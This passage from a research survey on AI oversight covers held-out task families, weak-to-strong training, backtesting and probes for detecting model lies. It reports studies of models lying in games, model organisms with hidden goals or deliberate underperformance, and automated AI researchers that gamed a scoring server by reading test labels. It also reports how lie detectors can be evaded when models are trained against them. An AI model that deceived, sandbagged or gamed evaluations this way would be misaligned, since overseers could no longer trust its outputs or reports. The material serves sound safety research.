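To do better, the team has to find out why the families differ. If the procedure helps a lot wherever the overseer lacks a text and very little elsewhere, the team can make a separate, narrower prediction for each group of families. EGAP's guide likewise says that researchers need a theory of which factors matter.

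Both intervals assume that the families are independent random draws from some population and that the new family comes from the same one. Five sets of reading questions and one set of mathematics problems aren't six independent families. Tasks beyond human ability are outside the population, so the true uncertainty for them is wider than any interval the team can calculate.

### Early tests of transfer

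Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure transfer across many kinds of task in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They studied reward models, which act as overseers by scoring other models' answers during training. They built 69 pairs of tasks, trained a reward model on one task in each pair, and had it choose the better of two answers on the other, where guessing would score 50%.

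In most pairs the two tasks were simply very different, and the results looked good. After training on Python programming, a reward model built on LLaMA-30B (an openly available language model) chose the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. It seemed to have learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction it was given.

Other pairs, which the researchers designed to expose particular mistakes, showed that it hadn't. When an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, the model often preferred the disobedient answer. Over all the pairs, the model was right 66% of the time, but it agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks whichever answer is more predictable to the untrained model. A team that held out only history and mathematics would have missed this, so the choice of families matters as much as their number.

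Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 difficult pairs into a benchmark and compared several ways of training the reward model. On the familiar tasks, ordinary fine-tuning reached 94% and a method that uses the model's internal activations reached 86%. On the new tasks, the activation method improved on the untrained model by 12% of what the model was capable of, compared with 4% for fine-tuning and the 48% that a perfect method would have gained. A team that chose by scores on the familiar tasks would have picked the method that did worse on the new ones.

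The researchers chose the 15 pairs partly because fine-tuning did badly on them, so this comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning. On the wider set of far-apart pairs, the two methods gained equally. The activation method also did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 pairs, so its better result is no reason for confidence.

One finding supports testing on small models first. The 30-billion-parameter model transferred well on mostly the same pairs as smaller models did, with a correlation of 0.95 for a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.74 for one with 3 billion. These models were within about a factor of ten in size, so nobody knows how far the pattern extends.

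Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, held out problems by difficulty instead of by subject. They used competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels. Levels 1 to 3 stood for tasks that people can supervise, and levels 4 and 5 for tasks that they can't. The models had access to people's solutions and marks only for levels 1 to 3.

The researchers trained evaluators on the easy problems, then used them to score solutions to the hard ones. The solving model wrote many solutions to each problem. Each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by the evaluator's score, and the researchers chose the answer with the highest total. This beat a plain majority vote, especially on the hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test covering all five levels. The researchers also found that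 reinforcement learning with supervision on easy problems alone could beat training on the full range of problems.

Sun and colleagues argue that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one, so an evaluator's skill should carry over further than a solver's. That may well be true of competition mathematics, where a hard problem often breaks into steps like those of an easy one. But their hard problems come from the same family as the easy ones, so the study is evidence about transfer to harder problems within a family, not to new families.

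### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor may face unfamiliar data as well as a stronger student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares this with a radiologist who misreads scans from a machine they haven't used. Burns and colleagues had shown that AlexNet, an old image classifier, could supervise a much better one. The 2025 paper repeated this with familiar images and then with images from new places or times. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

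| Images | Weak supervisor | Student | Student with three weighted supervisors | Strong model trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

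On familiar photographs, the student beat its supervisor by 12 points. On the other three sets the differences were 3, 1 and −0.5 points, although the strong model had far more room to improve. The student also scored below its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of distorted photograph. An experimenter who had tested only familiar photographs would have predicted a large gain that was absent from nearly all the other tests.

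Changing the data did less damage in some text tasks. When supervisors trained on which answers people find helpful had to judge which answers are harmless, the student recovered 22% of the gap to the ceiling, compared with 23% when the supervisors were trained on harmlessness. The student had three times as many training examples in the first case, which may have hidden some of the damage. Even so, the damage seems to vary widely between task families.

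The fourth column shows a proposed remedy, in which the student trains on labels from three supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, without seeing any correct labels. The remedy helps but leaves most of the gap. The researchers used a tenth of each new image dataset to choose their training settings, so the new datasets weren't entirely held out.

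### Automated researchers and overfitting

AI systems can try far more variants before a deadline than a person can, which makes overfitting a bigger problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better weak-to-strong training methods. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and submitted each method to a server that returned its score, the share of the performance gap recovered.

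Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chat tasks and had recovered 0.23 of the gap. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic then tried the copies' two best methods on tasks the copies hadn't worked on. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse.

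Two held-out families are too few to support a prediction. For the best method, the formula above gives a 95% prediction interval from about −4.5 to 5.9, on a scale where 1 is a perfect result. The interval is this wide because a single difference between two families gives very little information about how much families vary.

Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training systems it uses for its products, and found no statistically significant improvement. It cautions that this was an early trial of one idea with simple scoring. It attributes the limited transfer to the automated researchers exploiting features specific to the models and data they have.

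Some of them exploited those features openly. On mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the student to pick that answer. On a coding task, another copy found that it could run the programs against tests and read off the labels. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

It recommends letting automated researchers test their ideas on several domains as they work. This should favour methods that apply more widely, but those domains then become development tasks too. A team would still need task families that the automated researchers had never accessed, even through the scoring server.

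### Registered experiments on people and on deception

Few oversight experiments have followed a registered plan. One exception is *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 study of people checking a model's answers, for which Recchia and colleagues preregistered both experiments. They first reexamined the 2022 sandwiching data from Bowman and colleagues. On the MMLU questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who answered wrongly (5.6). This suggested that participants had answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. This strategy raises the combined score of person and model without any real checking, and it becomes useless once the model knows everything the person does. The pattern isn't proof, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, and it didn't appear in the QuALITY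 questions.

In its first experiment, *Confirmation bias* recruited 192 people and gave each of them four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, and the instructions recommended the habits that the 2022 participants had found useful. The researchers chose questions so that the model alone answered exactly three out of four correctly. They predicted that people working with the model would beat its 75%, but people were right 71% of the time, which was significantly lower.

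In 2022, participants using a model beat the model's own best score by about 10 points, but this benefit didn't carry over to the new task families. The model, the participants and the question format also differed, and any of these might explain the change.

Four of the eight registered predictions came true. Essentially, these four predicted that people would listen to the model, and listen somewhat less when it was wrong. The team also disclosed its departures from the plan. It reported simpler statistical models alongside the planned ones because some of those failed to produce usable estimates, and it corrected logical errors in the registered analysis.

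The main experiment, with 106 freelancers in the UK, used 48 questions from similar subjects. Participants read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a checklist written by GPT-4. *Confirmation bias* had preregistered the prediction that the checklist would raise accuracy. People with the checklist were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough that a true gain of more than about one percentage point on these questions is unlikely, judging by the reported averages and spreads.

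Registration mattered here because the researchers recruited people in two waves. In the first wave, people with the list did significantly worse (72% against 74%). In the second, they did slightly better (75% against 74%), though not significantly. A team without a plan could have stopped after the first wave and reported that research guidance harms oversight. But the procedure wasn't completely fixed, because the team changed the instructions and the pay between waves after noticing problems in the first.

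The finding that gave the study its title came from an analysis the team hadn't registered. People became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took that as support. This result would be a good prediction to register for a later experiment.

Preregistration can also be used in research on models that mislead. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested eight models in simple two-player games without asking any of them to deceive. The model chose an action and sent the other player a message, which counted as deceptive if it misstated the action. The person who classified the messages didn't know which condition each came from. Taylor and Bergen had preregistered three changes to the game, two of which made lying less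 useful.

In the basic game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the number of deceptive messages in 144 trials ranged from 0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71 for Llama 3 70B. When the other player had already moved, so that lying was useless, Llama's count fell to 25, and the six other models that had deceived in the basic game also deceived less often. The pattern was less consistent when the players' interests agreed, with Mixtral and Claude Haiku deceiving slightly more. Taylor and Bergen note that they ran 144 trials per condition instead of the registered 138. Their study had no overseer, but an experimenter could use a similar design to register a prediction of how often a model will mislead without instruction in a new task family.

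### Datasets of expert-marked errors

A test on several task families needs an answer key for each, and most datasets record only whether the final answer is right. With such a dataset, an overseer can reject a flawed argument for a bad reason and still be scored as correct. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five groups of long solutions in which experts marked the errors, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixed group on law, surgery and Lojban. An experimenter can therefore score separately whether the overseer noticed that a solution was flawed and whether it identified the actual flaw.

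On hard science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the flaw. The table gives the percentage of flaws that the best model and the human experts each identified.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80 | 34 |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77 | 60 |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason | 40 | 26 |
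| Law, sentence by sentence | 82 | 59 |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 87 | 87 |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 82 | 85 |

Everyone had trouble with arguments that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. These arguments are useful for testing oversight because a procedure that checks only final answers would pass all of them.

The human scores in the table understate what people can do, since some come from a single expert, such as the one clinician who took the medical test. The experts also disagreed about some errors. A Claude model judged whether each description of an error matched the expert's, so other Claude models could score higher because they describe mistakes the way the judge does. Recchia and colleagues add that people or models introduced many of the flaws on purpose, and that a deceptive system might make different ones.

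The spread between models is useful for sandwiching. On several of these datasets, Llama 3.3 70B did worst and at least one other model fell between it and the best result, so an experimenter can choose a weak overseer and a stronger system without searching for a performance gap. But because the datasets are public, a team that develops its procedure on them can't later count them as held out, and future models may train on them.

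### Backtesting on past events

Backtesting uses past events whose outcomes are already known to the experimenter. The experimenter picks a date and gives a model only information from before it. The model forecasts a later event, such as an election or the outcome of a drug trial, and an overseer who doesn't know the result judges the forecast. The experimenter then compares the judgement with what happened. No expert has to understand the model's reasoning, so the method still works when the model forecasts better than any human.

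The method works only if neither the model nor the overseer has learned the outcome. If the model's training data includes text from after the event, the model may recall the result instead of forecasting it, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model remembers the outcomes of 30% of the questions and forecasts 60% of the rest correctly. It will score 0.7 × 60 + 30 = 72%. Contamination also shrinks real differences between models or procedures. A model that forecasts 70% correctly and remembers the same share of outcomes would score 79%, so a 10-point advantage would look like 7 points.

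Remembered outcomes do further damage in an oversight experiment. A model that remembers how an event turned out will usually argue for the true outcome and can supply details that no real forecaster would have. An overseer could learn to trust those details, which would be missing from forecasts of future events. If the overseer is also a model, it may remember the same outcome and approve the forecast without judging it.

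Information from after the chosen date can leak into a test even when later documents are withheld. A web page with an old date may have later edits, and a search engine may rank results by what turned out to matter. The questions can also leak information. Someone who writes a question in hindsight about whether a particular small bank would fail has probably chosen that bank because it failed. To check for contamination, an experimenter can compare accuracy on similar events from just before and just after the end of the model's training data. A sudden drop at that point suggests that the model's earlier answers relied on memorized outcomes.

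Public answers cause the same problem outside forecasting. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited records of AI agents working on 15 benchmarks and found that agents often got credit by using information the tests should have withheld. One task asked for an efficient way to sort a list. The agent submitted a solution already published as the best possible, with no sign of having searched for it, and received full marks. A language model made the audit's initial judgements and the researchers' software checked them against the records, so individual findings may be wrong.

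A task family that the researchers have never used can still be familiar to the model. For each family, they should check whether they have tuned the procedure on that family and whether the model could have seen the answers.

### Effects of fixed families on the seven differences

Fixing the families in advance removes most of one difference between sandwiching and overseeing superhuman AI, because the procedure now has to work on tasks that researchers didn't use to develop it. A serious part of the difference remains, because the test can only include families that people, or some other answer key, can score. A team can hold out surgery or Lojban, but it can't hold out tasks whose results nobody could score, which are the tasks it wants to make predictions about. If procedures get worse as answers become harder to check, they will do better on the test families than on those tasks.

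Including task families with unrelated kinds of answer key can also reduce the risk that a procedure does well because the overseer and the answer key share errors. For example, a false belief that affects an expert's marks in surgery won't affect the result of an election or the output of a proof checker.

Choosing families in advance doesn't widen the capability gap, make it harder to close by teaching, or make the model try to mislead. A team can include families with different gaps and check whether the benefit shrinks as the gap widens, but the available models and overseers limit how wide a gap it can study.

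The model may still recognise the test. Public datasets make this easier because later models can train on the questions and on papers that describe them. A registered plan may also end up in training data, though a team can keep it private until the experiment is over. In backtesting, a model that knows the current date can also tell that a forecast about last year has no consequences.

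## Checking what the model knows by looking inside it

A test on held-out task families can show that an overseer catches 45% of a model's wrong answers, but it can't show why the model gave them. If a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the overseer sees the same answer whether the model never learned that the capital is Canberra, or learned it but answered "Sydney" because its instructions or training favoured a false answer.

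An overseer may be good at catching errors a model makes through ignorance and poor at catching errors it makes despite knowing the answer, or the reverse. A model that lacks the answer may contradict itself when asked again, and participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment reset their conversations to look for such contradictions. A model that knows the answer can tell a consistent false story. A superhuman system would seldom be wrong through ignorance, so an overseer would mostly need to catch errors the system makes despite knowing the answer.

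*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the text can't show whether a model is lying. Two models with different hidden goals both deny having a particular goal, which only one of them has. Telling the lie from the honest denial therefore requires the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text.

### The paired design

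The paired design combines an ordinary test of an overseer with evidence from inside the model.

1. The experimenter chooses questions with an answer key and a model that gives some wrong answers. Some of these should come from pressure or from training to mislead, so that both kinds of error occur.
2. The model answers the questions, and the experimenter saves its activations.
3. An overseer who sees only the text accepts or rejects each answer, using the procedure under test.
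4. The experimenter finds the wrong answers with the answer key.
5. For each wrong answer, the experimenter estimates from the activations whether the model represented the right one, without looking at the overseer's verdict.
6. The experimenter calculates how often the overseer caught errors of ignorance (the model didn't represent the right answer) and how often it caught knowing errors (the model did).

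As with chess advice, the experimenter also has to report how often the overseer rejected right answers.

Suppose the model gives 200 wrong answers and the overseer catches 90.

| Wrong answers | Number | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 90 | 45.0% |
| Errors of ignorance | 80 | 70 | 87.5% |
| Knowing errors | 120 | 20 | 16.7% |

The 45% describes neither kind of error well. It also depends on the mix. If s is the share of errors that come from ignorance, the overseer catches

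s × 87.5% + (1 − s) × 16.7%

of all errors. Here s is 0.4, which gives 45%. If a more capable model made only 5% of its errors through ignorance, the overseer would catch about 20%, without having become any worse at catching either kind.

This assumes that the experimenter sorted the errors perfectly. Suppose instead that the method in step 5 puts 20% of each kind in the wrong group, and misplaces caught and missed errors at the same rate. The ignorance group then contains 64 errors of ignorance and 24 knowing errors, and the overseer caught 56 + 4 = 60 of these 88, or 68.2%. The other group contains 96 knowing errors and 16 errors of ignorance, of which the overseer caught 16 + 14 = 30, or 26.8%. The difference between the groups shrinks from 71 percentage points to 41. If the method were wrong half the time, the overseer's catch rate would be 45% in both groups.

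An experimenter who knows the error rate can undo this blurring with the same correction that works for an imperfect answer key. With an error rate e and N wrong answers in total,

true number in a group = (observed number − e × N) / (1 − 2e)

For the ignorance group, this gives (88 − 0.2 × 200) / 0.6 = 80. The same formula recovers the number caught, (60 − 0.2 × 90) / 0.6 = 70.

The correction fails if the method and the overseer make related mistakes. Suppose false claims that sound true mislead both, and the method mislabels 40 of the 100 knowing errors that the overseer missed as errors of ignorance. The overseer then seems to have caught 70 of 120 errors of ignorance (58.3%) and 20 of 80 knowing errors (25%). The experiment's count of undetected knowing errors is 60 instead of 100, and the 40 it omits are convincing falsehoods that the overseer accepted.

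### Establishing what a model believes

The design needs a working definition of belief, because nobody can look up what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may contain clear proof of the fact, such as the result of a tool the model has just used. The model may state the fact when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Or its developers may have trained it on material it could predict well only by learning the fact. Under this definition, a model tells a knowing falsehood when it asserts something it believes to be false, even if the statement turns out to be true.

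One of their experiments comes close to the paired design. They asked models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and kept a question only if the model gave the same letter ten times out of ten. They then added a hint about the answer key that pushed the model towards another letter, and sampled up to 16 responses per question until they had both an honest and a dishonest answer. They discarded responses that mentioned the answer key, since these would have revealed the pressure. This left between 197 and 601 questions for each model. A detector then had to judge from the activations whether the answer under pressure matched the model's original answer. The paired design would also need an overseer who judges the same answers from the text.

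Asking a model questions without pressure can show what it believes if the experimenter's pressure was its only reason to lie. A model with its own reasons might lie under neutral questioning too. Experimenters therefore also use model organisms trained to mislead, but Smith and colleagues warned that such a model may not believe what its researchers assume it does.

In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute checked seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models in most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hold. For example, earlier researchers had trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing it. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered, the model still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

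Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms of their own on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested some beliefs indirectly. For example, an organism that believed the user was a woman used feminine verb forms when asked to translate a first-person sentence into French. On such tasks, the organisms built on the newer Qwen model showed the intended belief in 78% of cases.

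They point out that any such check is circular. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that some method can detect in some setting. The estimated error rate in the formula above has the same bias, because it comes from the cases where belief was easiest to establish.

### Tools for reading activations

**Linear probes.** A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations at one layer. If h is the list of activations and w a list of weights of the same length, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A standard function turns the result into a probability:

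p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The experimenter learns w and b from labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false. A simpler method sets w to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (a lie, say) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

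A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each set of the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, often tens of thousands. A language model usually labels each feature, for example "deception and manipulation", based on the texts that activate it most. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, but the result is only as informative as the features and their labels.

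Some methods put activations into words. The oldest, the logit lens, takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the step a model normally uses at the end to choose its next word. The output is a list of words the model would favour if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train a second persona inside the model instead of using a separate decoder. This persona can then comment using the model's own internal states. An answer in words is easy to use, but the experimenter has to find out whether it describes the activations or is only a plausible guess.

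### Models that answer differently for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built an early test of whether probes can find knowledge that a model's answers leave out. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, with "Bob" in the prompt, the models were trained to accept a sum only if it was the correct sum with its first digit raised by one. The researchers trained 96 such models, one for each combination of twelve question sets and eight base models with up to 12 billion parameters.

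In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, where the model answered wrongly. This mirrors the situation of an overseer who can check only easy work. A probe fitted to Bob's errors scored an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. When probes were trained on Alice and tested on Bob without the jump in difficulty, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

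The probes could have learned to predict the model's output instead of the truth. Only Bob's questions can show which one a probe has learned, because the model answers truthfully for Alice, which makes its output and the truth the same. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output. In the paired design, a probe that follows the output would treat the wrong answer as the model's belief, so it would classify every error the model knowingly made as ignorance. An experimenter therefore has to choose the layer using cases like Bob's, where the truth and the output differ.

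A probe trained on Bob's activations with correct labels recovered 98% of the gap, so the knowledge was almost fully present there. The difficulty was finding it without those labels. Two probing methods that need no labels did worse when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. One closed 15% of the gap, down from 54%.

They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without determining what was true. A detector trained only on activations from Alice's easy questions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could alert an overseer to unusual activations, but it couldn't distinguish lies from harmless differences.

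Bob's errors came from a fixed rule that the researchers wrote. The errors served no goal of the models, and the models had no reason to hide what they represented.

### Lying in games

Games give models a reason to lie without any instruction to do so. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a text version of the party game of the same name, in which two hidden impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without being voted out. The models received only the rules. Probes trained on unrelated examples of honest and dishonest text were applied to the language model Phi-4. They detected lying in the game with an AUROC of 0.94 and deception more broadly, including true statements meant to mislead, with an AUROC of 0.99.

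The 0.99 may overstate what the probe could do. The deception label nearly coincided with the impostor role, so a probe that recognised the role would score almost as well as one that recognised deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and tried to limit it by keeping the prompts to the bare rules. Recognising the role instead of deception would be a serious fault in the paired design, because an impostor sometimes tells the truth.

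They also tested whether the features of a sparse autoencoder could separate impostors from crewmates. A feature labelled as promoting honesty did so with an AUROC of 0.967, and one about deceptive actions scored 0.851. Several features about honesty scored 0.5, no better than guessing, and one about contexts involving deception scored 0.182, meaning it was usually more active for crewmates. When the researchers turned such features up or down to make impostors more honest, small changes had no effect and large ones made the model produce nonsense.

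In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) got a worse result from the same kind of tool. They gave 38 models the transcript of a game in which the model was secretly the leader of one faction and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. Every model lied at least once. The features that an automatic labeller had linked to deception mostly stayed inactive during the lies. Turning these features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B didn't stop the lying, although turning down a feature about bananas did keep the model from mentioning bananas.

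In a second task, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and looked at all the features together. The overall pattern separated responses that carried out an insider trade from those that refused. But the features that differed most concerned financial trading and the format of trading records, so the pattern may have reflected the responses' subject matter rather than their dishonesty. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they ran as few as two trials on some models. Still, the two studies together suggest that experimenters should test an autoencoder feature on known lies before using it, rather than choose it by its label.

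*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) found that models playing 1,100 games of Among Us misled each other mainly through evasive or ambiguous statements and seldom through outright lies. Even a perfect probe for knowing falsehoods would miss a true statement chosen to mislead. The paired design can include such answers only if the overseer's task is to judge whether an answer misleads, and the method in step 5 then has to look for the omitted fact.

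### Hidden goals and auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden objective and other people try to discover it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025, and *AuditBench* later reused two of the game's questioning techniques and replaced the human investigators with an AI agent.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that read or altered the model's activations helped the agent less than the best tools that used only the model's text. Five of the activation tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, success stayed at about 34%. Activation oracles were among the better tools, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders hardly helped on any type of model. Adjusting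 activations to make the model more honest cut overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%.

A useful signal may have been present but not used. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced relevant evidence when tested separately, yet the agent underused them, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did well with the same tools in a simpler setting. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped recover the word, as did methods that used only the model's text. Finding one word is much easier than finding an unknown habit. The paired design is closer to the easier case, because the experimenter already has the question and the right answer and only needs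 to check whether the model represented it.

Detectors that try to answer that narrower question have given conflicting results in 2026. Cooney and colleagues compared several on lies requested in a prompt and on lies told by their trained organisms. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing scores 0.50. The last column gives the AUROC on the organisms' lies.

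| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies | Trained lies, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Word probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A model that read the organisms' written reasoning scored much higher, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had selected the organisms' responses by looking for the belief in that reasoning, which favours this detector. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

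Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, reached a more hopeful conclusion using seven of the same organisms and an eighth of their own. They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations, each labelled by whether the model contradicted something established earlier in the text. Some of the probes read many words and six layers at once. On denials of a hidden goal, with the written reasoning removed, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two trained to hold a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics.

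The studies differ in their training data, probes and metrics. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold for calling something a lie. If every lie scored 0.4, every honest answer 0.3 and the threshold were 0.9, the detector would label every answer honest, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.50 despite an AUROC of 1. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on ordinary chat, which partly explains how a probe could have an AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52. But even by AUROC, their probes did worse than those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose strongest type of probe had a median of 0.908.

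When Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study of probes, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. Sorting errors into two groups also requires a threshold, and one that far off would put many errors in the wrong group.

It is also uncertain how much the probes gained from looking inside the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared them with a cruder method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". The cruder method had a median AUROC of 0.913 on the eight organisms, about the same as the probe. It needs access to the model's word probabilities but no training. On the MMLU questions with hints, the probe beat it on a few of the smaller models, and both were close to perfect on most larger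 ones.

The organism trained to do badly at mathematics is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right and the label wrong, because the model didn't necessarily believe it had the hidden goal when asked about it. When the conversation included an example of the bad behaviour, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Cooney and colleagues had found that, on 94% of new mathematics questions, organisms of this type reasoned about underperforming. Both the argument and this finding can be correct, since a model may represent its habit while solving a problem but not while answering a question about itself. But researchers who explain a probe's failures by doubting that the model held the belief need independent evidence each time. Otherwise, no result could count against the probe.

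### Representations a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) looks for the part of a model's activity that the model can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by comparison with people, who are unaware of most of what their brains do but can describe a mental image or a plan and reason with it.

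The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in the outside commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the result as a set of reportable representations in a band of middle layers, which the model can use flexibly. Once "France" is active, for example, the model can go on to the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked these representations, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities. *J-Space*, an explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, stresses that none of this settles whether the model has experiences.

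In the paired design, this method could separate knowledge that a model can reason with from information that a probe can extract but the model never uses. If a model answers wrongly while the right answer is among its reportable representations, that would be better evidence that it knew the answer than a probe's score alone. The right answer's absence would be only weak evidence of ignorance, because simple recall apparently works without these representations. A model could also have learned a false answer so thoroughly that it gives it by habit, while the true answer is represented elsewhere in its activations. Nobody has yet used the method to score an overseer separately on knowing errors and errors from ignorance.

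### Objections

A probe needs labelled examples, and people can only label what they can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. If researchers train a probe on 10,000 questions that people can answer correctly, a probe that tracks what is true fits all the labels, and so does one that tracks what an educated person would believe. The two differ only on questions that people get wrong, and the training set contains none of these. Experimenters can partly test which one a probe has learned by holding back questions on which a common belief is false, or by training on non-experts' labels and testing on experts' labels, as in sandwiching. Mallen and colleagues made such a test possible by giving Bob plausible mistakes instead of random ones. These tests still cover only questions that experts can answer.

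A probe may also respond to how true a statement sounds, or to something that usually accompanies lying, such as a tense conversation. The failed attempts to make models honest by adjusting features add to this concern, since a feature that only accompanies lying would detect it without controlling it. Mallen and colleagues found that probes built from the difference between averages influenced a model's output much more than ordinary trained probes, even though they scored lower on familiar questions. An experimenter can therefore test a probe by changing the activations along its direction and checking whether the model's answers change.

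Probes may also fail on new kinds of data, as supervisors did when their images came from another hospital. To address this, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 28 varied families of conversation. Performance on a separate test of agents with hidden side tasks kept improving as they added training data, up to the full set, which suggests that more data would help further. Results on that test also depended on how they worded the question they put to the model before the probe read its activations. Changing the wording shifted the AUROC by up to 0.33 for their smallest Qwen model and by at most 0.06 for the larger ones.

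What a model represents can change with the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model organism to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to behave normally with free users. Their probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, with false alarms on 2% of honest answers. The model also denied the goal to free users, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users doesn't have the goal. Activations recorded in one context are therefore weak evidence of what the same model represents in another, so an experimenter has to record them in the conversation where the model gave the wrong answer.

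Finally, a detector can stop working once developers train against it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector to help label data for further training. Depending on the conditions, the model either became more honest or kept deceiving in ways the detector missed. In the paired design, an experimenter should use the probe only to measure the overseer and keep the probe's scores out of the model's training. Repeatedly choosing among models by their probe scores could have a similar effect more slowly.

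### Effects on the seven differences

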